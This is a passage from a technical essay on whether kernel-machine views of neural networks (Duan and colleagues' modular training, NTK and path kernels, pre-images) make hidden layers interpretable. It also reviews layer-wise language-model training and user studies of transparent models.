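The margins overlap on all three data sets. Yet when Duan and colleagues projected the last hidden representations of the MNIST test images onto two dimensions, the digits formed much more distinct clusters in the kernel version than in the ordinary network. These clusters appeared on images not used in training, but the two networks' error rates differed by only 0.01 percentage points. The large visible difference in hidden geometry therefore did not correspond to a large difference in accuracy.

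The claim most relevant to interpretability is that a user can debug the network one layer at a time. Duan and colleagues argue for this but do not test it, and their appendix contains only data-set descriptions, settings and proofs. A simple test would be to plant a fault in a known layer, such as a badly chosen kernel width, and measure whether people who see the layers' losses find the fault sooner than people who see only the final error. The LeNet-5 experiment could not have tested the claim, because a single loss covered every layer below the output.

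### ResNet-18 in two modules

In their 2020 work on modular training, Duan and colleagues split ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, into two modules, the output layer and everything below it. They trained the lower module to match its kernel matrix to the target matrix as closely as possible, froze it, and then trained the output layer with the usual classification loss. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 94.93% accuracy, compared with 94.91% for end-to-end training. ResNet-152 reached 95.73% with modular training and 95.87% with end-to-end training.

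This is much stronger evidence of parity than the MNIST results, because the networks are far larger and the two methods share the same architecture. But the division is very coarse. Backpropagation still trains everything below the output layer as a single block, so a poor value of that block's objective would not show which of its layers caused the problem. In their abstract, Duan and colleagues argue that modules simplify the design of training pipelines and are easier to maintain and reuse. They no longer present interpretability as the benefit.

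The abstract gives more prominence to another result. When the output module was trained on ten labelled examples, one from each class, the network reached 94.88% accuracy. An end-to-end network with fifty labelled examples barely exceeded 20%. But the lower module had trained on all 50,000 images, with information about which pairs within each batch belonged to the same class. The end-to-end network had no such information. In principle, knowing whether each pair of images shares a class is enough to sort the images into ten groups, and ten labelled examples are then enough to name the groups. Still, if one example per class is enough to place the output layer's boundaries, the lower module must map most test images close to others of their class in the hidden space.

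Duan and colleagues also checked whether the lower module's objective predicts the final accuracy. They trained the lower part of a LeNet-5 on MNIST for different numbers of epochs, froze each version, and trained an output module on top until it converged. Accuracy generally rose with the objective, and the relation was almost perfect among the most accurate networks. In theory, a layer with a better loss can support a worse classifier, but this was not a serious problem here. The test was limited, though, because the networks differed only in how long they had trained. The relation was also weaker among the less accurate networks, where a user is most likely to need a diagnosis.

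The same objective can help someone choose which of several frozen lower modules to reuse for a new classification task. Duan and colleagues pass a sample of the new task's training data through each module and calculate how well its kernel matrix matches the task's target matrix. A high value means that the module already separates the new classes. The calculation requires no training, so the user can compare the modules without training an output module on each.

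They tried this on fifteen tasks, one for each pair of six CIFAR-10 classes. They trained one ResNet-18 on each task and used 10% of the training data to estimate how useful each network would be for the other tasks. The estimates agreed well with the accuracy that output modules achieved on top of the frozen networks. For example, the module trained to distinguish trucks from dogs was useful for distinguishing automobiles from cats.

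This is the most practical use of a layer's objective in either work. It lets the user predict an outcome before training for it, and helps them decide which module to keep. The prediction uses only distances between examples, so the user doesn't need to know what any unit stands for or where its hyperplane lies.

### Other ways to give a layer a target

Wu, Masoomi and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-wise Learning of Kernel Dependence Networks*, reached a similar target in a different way. Each layer of their network applies linear weights and then the feature map of a Gaussian kernel. They choose the weights to maximise the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence, between the layer's output and the labels. In effect, this raises the kernel value for pairs of examples in the same class and lowers it for pairs in different classes. They require the weight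 vectors to have length one and be perpendicular to each other, which lets them find the weights by repeatedly computing eigenvectors instead of by gradient descent.

The measure also determines the depth of the network. After rescaling, its maximum is 1, and Wu and colleagues stop adding layers when it exceeds 0.99. On eight small data sets, this took three to eight layers on average. On the five real data sets, mean test accuracy was 97% to 100%. Ordinary networks trained with the usual classification loss reached 79% to 100%, but they had to use the depths and widths that the kernel method selected.

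One of the eight data sets had random labels. The kernel dependence network fitted them perfectly, and the dependence measure reached 1.00, slightly higher than the 0.96 to 0.99 on the five real data sets. Test accuracy was 38%. This confirms that a layer can achieve the target geometry on its training examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Ordinary networks of the same size also scored 1.00 on the random labels, so a user who monitored only the dependence measure during training would not have detected the overfitting in either case.

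Gated linear networks, which Joel Veness and colleagues developed at DeepMind, use hyperplanes much more explicitly. Each unit has a few hyperplanes in the space of the original inputs, usually placed at random. Which side of each hyperplane an input falls on determines which of several stored weight vectors the unit uses. The unit uses those weights to combine the predictions of the layer below into its own prediction of the label, and it learns from its own error. Researchers can therefore measure how well each unit predicts. But training changes only the stored weights, so the hyperplanes don't move.

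Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, from 2022, gives each layer a target without using explicit hyperplanes or pairs of examples. Each layer learns to produce high activity on real examples and low activity on deliberately corrupted ones, where activity is usually the sum of the squared outputs. A user can check how well each layer distinguishes the two. As in kernel networks, this measures the layer's progress but doesn't show which properties of the input the layer uses.

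### Larger networks

Modular training with one boundary, just below the output, matched end-to-end training on CIFAR-10. Strictly layer-wise training has a weaker record. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) states that no earlier layer-wise method can match end-to-end backpropagation. It also reports that networks trained end to end tend to settle layer by layer. If that holds generally, a user could track each layer's progress without giving up end-to-end backpropagation.

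Width seems to matter a great deal in layer-wise training. In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, Mansur and Zylberberg (2026) trained four- and eight-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a loss that needs no labels, then measured how well a nearest-neighbour classifier performed on the final representation. In the layer-wise runs, they trained and froze one layer at a time, as in kernel networks.

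At ordinary widths, end-to-end training was clearly better. With four layers, the two methods were almost equal at 16 times the ordinary width, and layer-wise training was better in all three runs at 32 times. This reversal happened partly because the end-to-end networks got worse late in training. In one example, the end-to-end network peaked at 77.43% and ended at 75.39%, while the layer-wise network peaked at 78.29% and stayed near that level. With eight layers, the layer-wise networks almost matched the end-to-end networks at 16 times the ordinary width.

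These results make strict layer-wise training look more promising than it did before, although it required very wide layers. They also show that ranking networks by training loss can favor the less accurate one. In the widest four-layer networks, layer-wise training finished with a worse training loss than end-to-end training but better classification accuracy. This is less surprising than it would be for the pairwise loss of kernel networks, because the loss here did not use labels.

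The largest experiments used language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) divided models with about 125 million and 400 million parameters into two or four blocks of consecutive layers. Each block below the last had a temporary output network and its own prediction loss, and no gradient passed between blocks. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to 2 billion parameters in a similar way, but each block predicted through a copy of the final output layer's weights, so some information from the top still reached the blocks below. Both methods trained all the blocks at the same time instead of one after another.

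The table gives the increase in perplexity over end-to-end training. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a smaller increase is better. The first two rows come from the best settings Moon and colleagues found, with their differences in loss converted to perplexity. The other three come from Yin and colleagues, who used different texts, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

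| Parameters | Two blocks | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 400 million | 2.7% | 6.4% |
| 340 million | 3.6% | 11.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| 2 billion | 3.1% | 6.1% |

With four blocks, the gap narrows as the models grow, but it widens with more blocks. This makes it harder to use local losses to find faults, because a local loss can locate a fault only to within its block, and with four blocks each block contained three to six layers. Smaller blocks would narrow the search, but they would probably reduce accuracy further, and each additional block needs its own output network during training. Yin and colleagues did not try eight blocks, partly because the extra output networks would have increased the computation per token by 89% in their smallest model.

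Local training makes the intermediate stages of these models easier to read in one respect. Each block learns to predict the next token, so a user can look at its prediction directly. In the models that Yin and colleagues trained locally, the predictions of intermediate blocks agreed with the model's final prediction 71–75% of the time. When they applied the final output layer to the intermediate layers of a model trained by backpropagation, agreement was 16–51%. The comparison somewhat favours local training, because locally trained blocks have small trained networks that help turn their representations into predictions. A block's prediction also doesn't show how the block computed it.

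Moon and colleagues come closer than Duan and colleagues to using local losses for diagnosis. When they plotted the loss of each of four blocks during training, the curves almost coincided, so the first block did nearly as well as the whole model. The final loss alone would not have revealed this. They attribute it to each block learning to predict the next token by itself and doing little to prepare useful features for the blocks above. Kernel networks have a similar weakness in theory, since every hidden layer has the same target.

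Moon and colleagues also tried to change what the blocks learn by training them to predict the token after next as well as the next one. In the 400-million-parameter model with four blocks, adding this task to the first block alone reduced the gap in loss from 0.075 to 0.062, while adding it to every block except the last increased the gap to 0.086. They found this difference by training both versions, since nothing in the original blocks' loss curves indicated that the effect would depend on which blocks were given the task.

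## Are the units of ordinary networks already hyperplanes in a feature space?

Kernel networks get their hyperplanes by replacing ordinary units with kernel machines. In their 2020 work on modular training, Duan and colleagues showed that this replacement is unnecessary, because an ordinary network is already a stack of kernel machines if one draws its layer boundaries in a different place. They could therefore train an ordinary ResNet-18 with a method designed for kernel machines. But this is also a problem for the claim about interpretability, because a description that fits every network can't explain why some networks are easier to interpret than others.

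### Moving the nonlinearity

Duan and colleagues count a layer's activation function as the first step of the next layer instead of the last step of its own. Take a network with one hidden layer and one output, leaving out the biases:

f(x) = w₂ · Φ(W₁x),

where Φ applies the activation function to each component. On the usual view, the hidden layer computes Φ(W₁x) and the output layer takes a weighted sum of the result. On the new view, the first layer computes only F₁(x) = W₁x, and the output layer computes

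f₂(z) = ⟨w₂, Φ(z)⟩.

This is a kernel machine with Φ as its feature map and k(u, v) = ⟨Φ(u), Φ(v)⟩ as its kernel. The first layer is also a set of kernel machines, with a feature map that leaves the input unchanged. Any nonlinearity after the network's last weighted sum can count as part of the loss. Deeper networks work the same way.

In the hand-worked XOR network, F₁(x) becomes (x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output layer applies the ReLU and then the weights (1, −2). The outputs for all four inputs stay the same.

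The feature space has one dimension for each unit in the layer, so it is finite. One can write out the weight vector in full, and the network doesn't have to compare each new input with a set of centres. This makes it much faster than a Gaussian kernel machine, but it also means there is no list of examples and coefficients to inspect, only the ordinary weights. Duan and colleagues stress that these are exactly the weights the network had before.

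This description needs a small adjustment for convolutional layers, which apply one filter at every position of an image. The kernel machines at different positions share a weight vector, but each has its own kernel because its feature map first extracts the patch around its position. In a fully connected layer, the units share one kernel and have different weight vectors. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels is therefore a single hyperplane in a 576-dimensional space, and the layer applies it to every patch of the image.

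### A description that fits every network

Describing hidden units as hyperplanes changes neither the network's weights nor the function it computes. A network that has random weights or has memorised random labels is as much a stack of kernel machines as any other, so the description can't explain why one network is easier to interpret than another. It also adds very little for a single hidden unit, since the weights already give its flat boundary.

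A universal description can still be useful. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, yet the factors distinguish one number from another. Similarly, the kernel view is useful if it leads to a theorem or a measurement that differs from network to network.

The hyperplane description does lead to a theorem that gives the layers below the output a target independent of the output weights. The theorem is less general than the description because it requires Φ(F₁(x)) to have the same length for every input. The XOR network fails this condition, since its hidden representations have lengths 0, 1 and √5. To meet this condition, Duan and colleagues rescaled the last hidden representation of their networks to length one. They saw no significant difference in performance, but the rescaling changes the function the network computes.

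The view also leads to a measurement, the match between a module's kernel matrix and the target, which helped in choosing modules for reuse. One can calculate this match from the hidden representations without knowing about kernel machines, but the theory gives a reason to expect it to predict accuracy.

### A test with random labels

The theorem concerns the best possible networks. Duan and colleagues used a toy problem to check whether training finds them. They generated 1,000 random inputs of 32 numbers each and gave each input a random label from ten classes. The lower module had 512 ReLU units followed by a layer with two outputs. The network applied tanh, which has values between −1 and 1, to these two numbers and rescaled the pair to length one. An output layer then turned the pair into ten class scores. They trained this network once end to end and once in two modules, with the lower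 module learning only to reduce the kernel values between examples of different classes.

Each hidden representation is a point on a circle, so a plot shows it completely. Duan and colleagues conclude from the plots that, given enough training, the two methods produce the same function on the training data. The proof doesn't guarantee this result because it covers only two classes, which can sit at opposite points of the circle, while the test uses ten, which can't all be opposite one another. The test therefore provides some evidence about a case the proof doesn't cover.

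This experiment is weak evidence about anything larger. The comparison is visual, and the pairwise objective doesn't change if the whole circle rotates, so "the same function" can mean only the same arrangement. The labels are random, so nothing the network learns would carry over to new inputs. The lower module also has more than 17,000 weights for 1,000 examples, so the test probably doesn't cover a module that falls far short of its target. The experiment's heading refers to identical "learning dynamics", but the conclusion is about where training ends. Two methods can reach the same arrangement through different intermediate states, which are what a person monitoring training sees.

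### Very wide networks

Other researchers connect ordinary networks to kernel machines by treating the whole network as one linear model. The feature vector of an input x is the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights:

φ(x) = ∇f(x; w), k_w(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩.

This kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its value for two inputs is high if a small change to the weights that raises the network's output for one input also raises it for the other. The feature space has one dimension for each weight, and the hyperplane represents the whole network, not a single unit.

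Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, derives the connection from a linear approximation. Near the starting weights w₀,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ⟨∇f(x; w₀), w − w₀⟩,

which is linear in w. If one trains on the squared error with very small steps, the output at x changes at a rate proportional to

−Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ) k_w(xᵢ, x).

Each training example changes the output at x in proportion to its error and its kernel value with x. If the kernel stayed constant during training, training would be exactly kernel regression, which has a closed-form solution. The kernel stays nearly constant if the network is very wide and its weights have a suitable scale, because each weight then has to move only a little.

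For one hidden layer of ReLU units with fixed output weights of ±1, the kernel is x·x′ times the share of hidden units that have both inputs on the active side of their hyperplanes. With many random hyperplanes through the origin, that share depends only on the angle between the inputs. It is a half if they point the same way, a third if they are 60 degrees apart and zero if they point in opposite directions. The kernel value for a pair of inputs can change only when a hyperplane moves across one of them, and in a very wide network the hyperplanes move so little that the share hardly changes.

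The theory lets a user calculate before training which patterns of labels the network will fit quickly and which slowly. The training errors can be split into components along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, and each component shrinks exponentially at a rate set by its eigenvalue. But the hidden units stay close to their random starting positions, so examining them reveals little. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) contrasts the theory's definition of a feature with the one interpretability researchers use, and finds the theory's definition mathematically precise but of limited help for interpretation.

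A fixed kernel also limits what a model can learn efficiently. Sutherland cites a result by Yehudai and Shamir that kernel methods need a number of examples roughly exponential in the input dimension to learn a single ReLU unit. Gradient descent on the unit itself needs only a polynomial number. Kernel models therefore have great difficulty learning one hyperplane, although their training dynamics are the most tractable.

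The proofs require extremely wide networks. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the training error of a sufficiently wide two-layer network decays exponentially. For tanh units, the theorem requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ units with 16 training inputs and at least 10¹⁶ with 32. These widths are sufficient but may not be necessary, so narrower networks might behave the same way.

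Experiments suggest that many networks don't keep a fixed kernel during training. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, trained convolutional networks to distinguish aeroplanes from frogs and measured how far the kernel matrix rotated from its starting direction. Rotation generally increased with the ratio of depth to width. With small starting weights, the kernel was almost the same from one random start to the next, yet it still rotated substantially during training in deep networks, so consistency at the start doesn't guarantee a fixed kernel later. Wide, shallow, fully connected networks came much closer to the fixed kernel that the theory assumes, and with larger starting weights their kernels were nearly constant.

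In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared trained networks with kernel regression. They found that adding a layer changed the network's error and the matching kernel regression's error by different amounts. The kernel methods derived from neural networks that Duan and colleagues list reached 81% to 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, at least five percentage points below their ResNet-18. This gap is consistent with a benefit from a feature space that changes during training, but it isn't a clean measure of that benefit because the architectures differ.

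### The tangent kernel after training

One can compute the same kernel from a trained network's weights, even if the kernel changed a great deal during training. Sutherland recommends this "empirical" kernel for understanding what happens locally during training. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) used it to look for learned features. Each eigenvector of the kernel matrix assigns a number to every example, so one can check whether the numbers match a property a person would recognise.

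Lin first tried a network that adds two numbers a and b modulo 29. Earlier work had established that such a network represents its inputs as waves, first in a and b separately and then in their sum and difference. The top 56 eigenvectors matched the waves in a and b almost perfectly, and the next 56 matched the waves in a + b and a − b. The second match developed during training and improved fastest around when accuracy on new examples began to rise suddenly. The first match was present before training because it follows from how the inputs are coded. So a match between an eigenvector and a meaningful property does not prove that the network learned the property.

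In the language model Gemma-3-270M, Lin searched for 14 grammatical properties of the next word, such as being a noun or a past-tense verb. For 13 of them, the best eigenvector detected the property better than the best direction from principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which hidden representations vary most. For plural words, the eigenvector ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the principal component. This is closer to reading what a network represents than anything in the work on kernel networks. However, Lin needed labels to find the right eigenvectors and did not test whether changing the model along them would change its output.

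### Kernels that depend on the path of training

In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), Pedro Domingos dropped the requirement that the kernel stay constant. The idea is to add up the kernel's values over the whole of training. If k_t is the tangent kernel at time t, the path kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∫ k_t(x, x′) dt.

With infinitely small training steps, the chain rule gives the trained network's output as

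f(x; w_T) = f(x; w₀) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ ℓ′ₙ(t) k_t(x, xₙ) dt,

where ℓ′ₙ(t) is the derivative of the loss on example n with respect to the network's output. The integrals run from the start of training to its end at time T. Domingos rewrites the sum as Σₙ aₙ(x) K(x, xₙ) + b(x), which looks like a kernel machine with the training examples as centres. A person could then trace a prediction to the examples that contributed most. Domingos concludes that the weights are in effect a superposition of training examples, and that deep networks largely memorise their data instead of discovering new representations.

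In a real kernel machine, though, the coefficients are constants. Here aₙ(x) is an average of ℓ′ₙ weighted by k_t(x, xₙ), so it differs for every new input, and b(x) is the output of the untrained network. If the coefficients can vary freely with x, almost any function can be written in this form by setting the first example's coefficient to f(x)/K(x, x₁) and the rest to zero. The resemblance to a kernel machine therefore adds no information beyond the integral itself. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, also find the varying coefficients hard to interpret and prefer the more modest statement that the rate of change of the network's output is, at each moment, exactly a kernel machine.

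Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the assumption of infinitely small training steps. Their result is exact for finite networks and real training steps, but in general it gives a separate kernel machine for each step. For classifiers with the usual loss, they obtain a single kernel machine by treating the final log-softmax, which turns class scores into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The derivative of the loss then depends only on the label and stays constant throughout training. Duan and colleagues treat the log-softmax as part of the loss. Whether a network is a single kernel machine therefore depends partly on whether the log-softmax is counted as part of the network or the loss.

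The kernel itself comes from training, so the formula does not show that networks fail to learn representations. *Training Neural Networks as Learning Data-adaptive Kernels* (Dou and Liang, 2019) proves that when a two-layer ReLU network trains on squared error until the gradient is zero, its final function is the best least-squares fit within the feature space that training has produced. The network has therefore learned a feature space and a linear model in it at the same time. The fit is least-squares because, at zero gradient, the remaining error is uncorrelated with the output of every hidden unit.

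Two recent papers extend the path formula to training methods used in practice. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) covers random batches and common optimisers such as Adam. Its formula describes the expected output, with an error proportional to the learning rate, and its smoothness assumption excludes ReLU networks. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact version for AdamW, a variant of Adam. This version splits a prediction into contributions from each weight, training example and training step, plus a term for weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training.

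Eichin and colleagues tested these contributions on a small image classifier by keeping only the weights with the highest scores and setting the others to zero, except in the output layer. With 70% to 99% of the weights removed, accuracy was comparable to that of a standard method that retrains the network after each round of removal. In a network that learned addition modulo 113, the scores suggested that the middle layers formed a reusable mechanism before the outer layers adapted to it. Eichin and colleagues then transplanted the trained attention layer and the first linear layer after it into a network with otherwise random weights. The new network generalised within 200 steps, compared with almost 2,000 for the original.

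The method also scales to larger models, with some shortcuts. Eichin and colleagues applied it to the 1.7-billion-parameter language model EuroLLM by simulating one update at each of 37 saved checkpoints. Most of the improvement came from the feedforward layers until about step 60,000, after which the attention layers contributed more. These results describe how training progressed, but they don't show what any layer represents.

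The scores were less successful at tracing predictions to training data, which was the original attraction of the path kernel. *TRAK* (2023) proposes judging such methods by whether they predict the result of retraining the model on a subset of the data. TRAK's method approximates the network by a kernel machine based on the empirical tangent kernel. In tests on small image classifiers, no method did well, and TRAK slightly outperformed the scores from the exact formula. An exact account of one training run needn't predict the result of another, because removing an example changes the path of training and therefore the contributions of all the other examples.

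## Can a person read what a hyperplane in a feature space stands for?

A kernel unit is harder to read than the OR and AND units of the hand-worked XOR network because its weights apply to the often infinitely many coordinates of a feature space instead of to named inputs. Duan and colleagues write that the weight vector is "usually not accessible" in practice, so anyone interpreting the hyperplane has to learn about this vector indirectly.

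### Weights on training examples

The representer theorem explains why anyone can train such a unit at all. Suppose training minimises a loss that depends only on the unit's outputs for the N training examples, plus a penalty that grows with the length of the weight vector w. Then the best w has the form

w = Σ αₙ φ(xₙ),

a weighted sum of the images of the training examples. To see why, split any w into a part v of this form and a part u perpendicular to the image of every training example. The inner product of u with each image is zero, so u has no effect on the training outputs or the loss. It only makes w longer, which raises the penalty, so the best w has no such part. A search through infinitely many dimensions becomes a search for N numbers. Honeine and Richard (2011), in *Preimage Problem in Kernel-Based Machine Learning*, trace the theorem back to work by Kimeldorf and Wahba on splines.

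On MNIST, this gives each unit up to 55,000 coefficients, one for every training image. An ordinary first-layer unit has 784 weights, one for each pixel, which a reader can display as a 28 × 28 picture.

The coefficients can also mislead. If the layer below has reached the target geometry, all the examples of a class coincide in feature space, so only the sum of their coefficients matters. A coefficient of +1 on one picture of a 3 gives the same unit as +1,000 on that picture and −999 on another. The length of w is also the same, so the penalty doesn't favour the simpler list. Keeping a single centre per class shortens the list, but any 3 would serve as well as any other, and the chosen picture wouldn't show which strokes led the lower layer to map the 3s to the same point.

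### Looking for a matching input

An input x whose image φ(x) equals w is called a pre-image of w, and we could display it to show what the unit stands for. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) notes that a pre-image is easy to compute for some kernels if it exists, but that it typically doesn't. With a Gaussian kernel, as Honeine and Richard explain, the image of an input is a single bump centred on it, while w is a sum of bumps with different centres. Such a sum never equals a single bump, so the pre-image problem is to find an input whose image comes as close to w as possible.

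The kernel unit that solved XOR shows how poor the best match can be. Its weight vector is

w = 5φ(0, 1) + 5φ(1, 0) − 5φ(0, 0) − 5φ(1, 1).

All images have length 1 under a Gaussian kernel, so the image closest to w belongs to the input with the highest output. Two inputs tie for the highest output, (−0.27, 1.27) and (1.27, −0.27). Neither is a training example, and the image of each is 65 degrees from w. Someone who saw only the first would conclude that the unit detects "second input on, first input off" and miss that it also detects the reverse.

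Pre-images work better for vectors that lie near the feature-space images of real data. Kwok and Tsang (2004), in *The Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods*, removed noise from handwritten digits in a feature space and recovered pictures by matching distances to the ten nearest training images. They also grouped 3,000 digits into ten clusters and recovered a picture of each cluster's centre. These pictures looked better than plain averages, but Kwok and Tsang warn that such a picture may fall outside the distribution of the data. The weight vector of a classifying unit is harder to turn into a picture because it points from one class towards another and needn't lie near any example.

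*Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA* (N'konzi and Klus, 2026) still calls the problem a longstanding challenge. It proposes a closed-form solution for kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a feature space. Roughly, the method applies the coefficients to the training inputs instead of their images in the feature space, then adds the result to the average input. It matched or beat earlier methods at reconstructing data, with less computation. It was not designed for reading classifiers, and it would work poorly for that, as XOR shows. The weighted sum for XOR is 5(0, 1) + 5(1, 0) − 5(0, 0) − 5(1, 1) = (0, 0), because the sum captures only how the two classes differ on average, and their averages are equal. The method therefore returns the centre of the square, where the unit's output is zero.

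### Linear models with too many inputs

The hyperplane description is appealing partly because many people believe linear models are easy to interpret. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that this depends on what "interpretable" means, and distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if we understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it converges to a unique solution.

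Linear models do well on algorithmic transparency, but they are no longer simulatable when they have very many inputs, or decomposable when their inputs are heavily engineered. Lipton concludes that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a large linear model.

A first-layer kernel unit on MNIST is far from simulatable, even though it is a linear model in its feature space. Computing one output requires comparing the new image with 55,000 others at 784 pixels each, which takes about 43 million subtractions.

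Decomposability fails in the later layers, where the inputs are the outputs of other learned units. Even if each input has a clear meaning, its weight may not. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. The hand-worked XOR network, whose output is h₁ − 2h₂, has the same problem. h₁ is largest when both inputs are on, where the answer is 0, even though its positive weight seems to mean that a larger h₁ makes an answer of 1 more likely.

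Kernel networks have the strongest claim to algorithmic transparency, but only for the output unit. The output unit's training problem is convex once the layers below are frozen, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The hidden layers have no such guarantee. In the XOR example, coefficients of ±5 bring the pairwise loss almost to zero, and reversing all their signs gives the same loss. Halfway between these two solutions, every coefficient is zero, all four outputs coincide, and the loss is 0.5. This loss is therefore not convex, because a convex loss can't be higher at the halfway point than at both ends.

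*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) defines one class of models as more interpretable than another if questions about its models' decisions take less computation to answer. Under this definition, and assuming P ≠ NP, linear models are strictly more interpretable than neural networks, as is commonly believed. Another result suggests that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones.

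To find the fewest yes-or-no inputs that would have to change to reverse a linear classifier's decision, one can sort the inputs by how far each would move the score and change them in that order. This method doesn't work for a kernel unit, because the unit is linear in feature-space coordinates that a user can't set independently. With the feature map (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂), for example, no input has x₁ = 0 and x₁x₂ = 1.

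### Do people use transparent models better?

Lipton's argument is conceptual. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four pre-registered experiments to test what 3,800 people did with a transparent linear regression when estimating the prices of New York apartments.

The main experiment randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model that predicted apartment prices from either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. These four groups saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, they went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

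People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were clearly better at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow their model's predictions more closely than people given the eight-input model with its coefficients hidden, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

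In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer put them at a disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this on another 800 people by showing half of them a warning that the apartment was unusual. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one.

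In the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight coefficients did worst of the four at guessing the model's predictions, behind even the groups that saw no coefficients. The comparison was not planned, but it is a bad sign for kernel units, because eight coefficients on things like the number of bathrooms and maintenance fees were already too many for these participants.

However, the participants were members of the public, and people who train networks have more expertise and more specific questions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they themselves used the visible coefficients to design an apartment that the model would get wrong. Transparency helped people who were looking for a fault and knew how to use the coefficients to find one.

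### Several meanings for one hyperplane

A unit with a short, accurate description may still not stand for any one thing. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Black and colleagues show one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and another in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. No single name covers all the inputs on the active side of either unit's boundary in the space of its inputs.

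A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. Black and colleagues describe a hypothetical unit A that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and a unit B that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose each of these raises its unit's output to 1. A unit in the next layer that computes relu(A + B − 1.5) then returns 0.5 for a car wheel and 0 for a cat ear or a dog nose alone. It can therefore detect car wheels even though both of its inputs also respond to other things. However, it also returns 0.5 when a cat ear and a dog nose appear together, so the scheme works best when the features that share units rarely occur at the same time.

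Kernel networks have less to keep a unit from mixing several features than ordinary networks do. Some researchers think a ReLU encourages features to line up with individual units because it acts on each unit separately. But a Gaussian kernel in the next layer depends only on the distances between hidden representations, and rotating the whole representation doesn't change these. Suppose one unit detects 3s and another detects 8s. Rotating by 45 degrees replaces them with one unit that responds to both digits and one that responds to the difference between them. The kernel matrix stays the same, so the next layer can compute the same functions. Apart from any effect of the weight penalty, the layer's loss is the same for the readable pair as for the mixed pair.

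For this reason, many interpretability researchers no longer expect single units to have meanings. They look for learned features in combinations of units, for example with sparse autoencoders.

### Explanations from training examples

The list of coefficients is more useful for explaining one output than for describing a whole unit. Apart from the bias, the output for an input x is the sum of the contributions αₙk(xₙ, x). For example, when the XOR unit returns 2 at (0, 1), that input's own centre contributes 5 and the other three centres together contribute −3. With a narrow Gaussian, distant examples contribute almost nothing, so a few training images may account for most of an output.

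Lipton describes a similar method for any network, finding the training examples whose hidden representations are closest to that of the new input. Doctors sometimes justify a treatment in this way, by citing earlier cases. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* argues that the path kernel supplies the exact space for such comparisons, though the coefficients vary with the input, so there is no fixed list of them to read.

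These contributions don't show how the output would change if one removed an example and retrained, but a single kernel machine trained on squared error allows a direct calculation. Honeine and Richard give its coefficients as the solution of (K + ηI)α = y, where K is the kernel matrix and η sets the strength of the penalty. From this one can derive the error that the machine would make on example i if it had been trained without that example:

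yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = αᵢ / [(K + ηI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

The answer is exact and requires no retraining. In a kernel network, it holds only for a single squared-error layer when the layers below do not change.

Convex formulations connect the hidden units of ordinary networks to training examples more directly. In 2020, Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen showed that training a sufficiently wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and weight decay is equivalent to a convex problem. Their method uses every way a hyperplane can divide the training examples into those that turn a unit on and those that leave it off. Once this division is fixed, a unit's outputs on the training examples are linear in its weights. A line can divide the four XOR inputs in 14 of the 16 conceivable ways, all except XOR itself and its reverse. The number of divisions grows roughly as Nᵈ for N examples in d dimensions, so nobody can list them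 all for a set of images.

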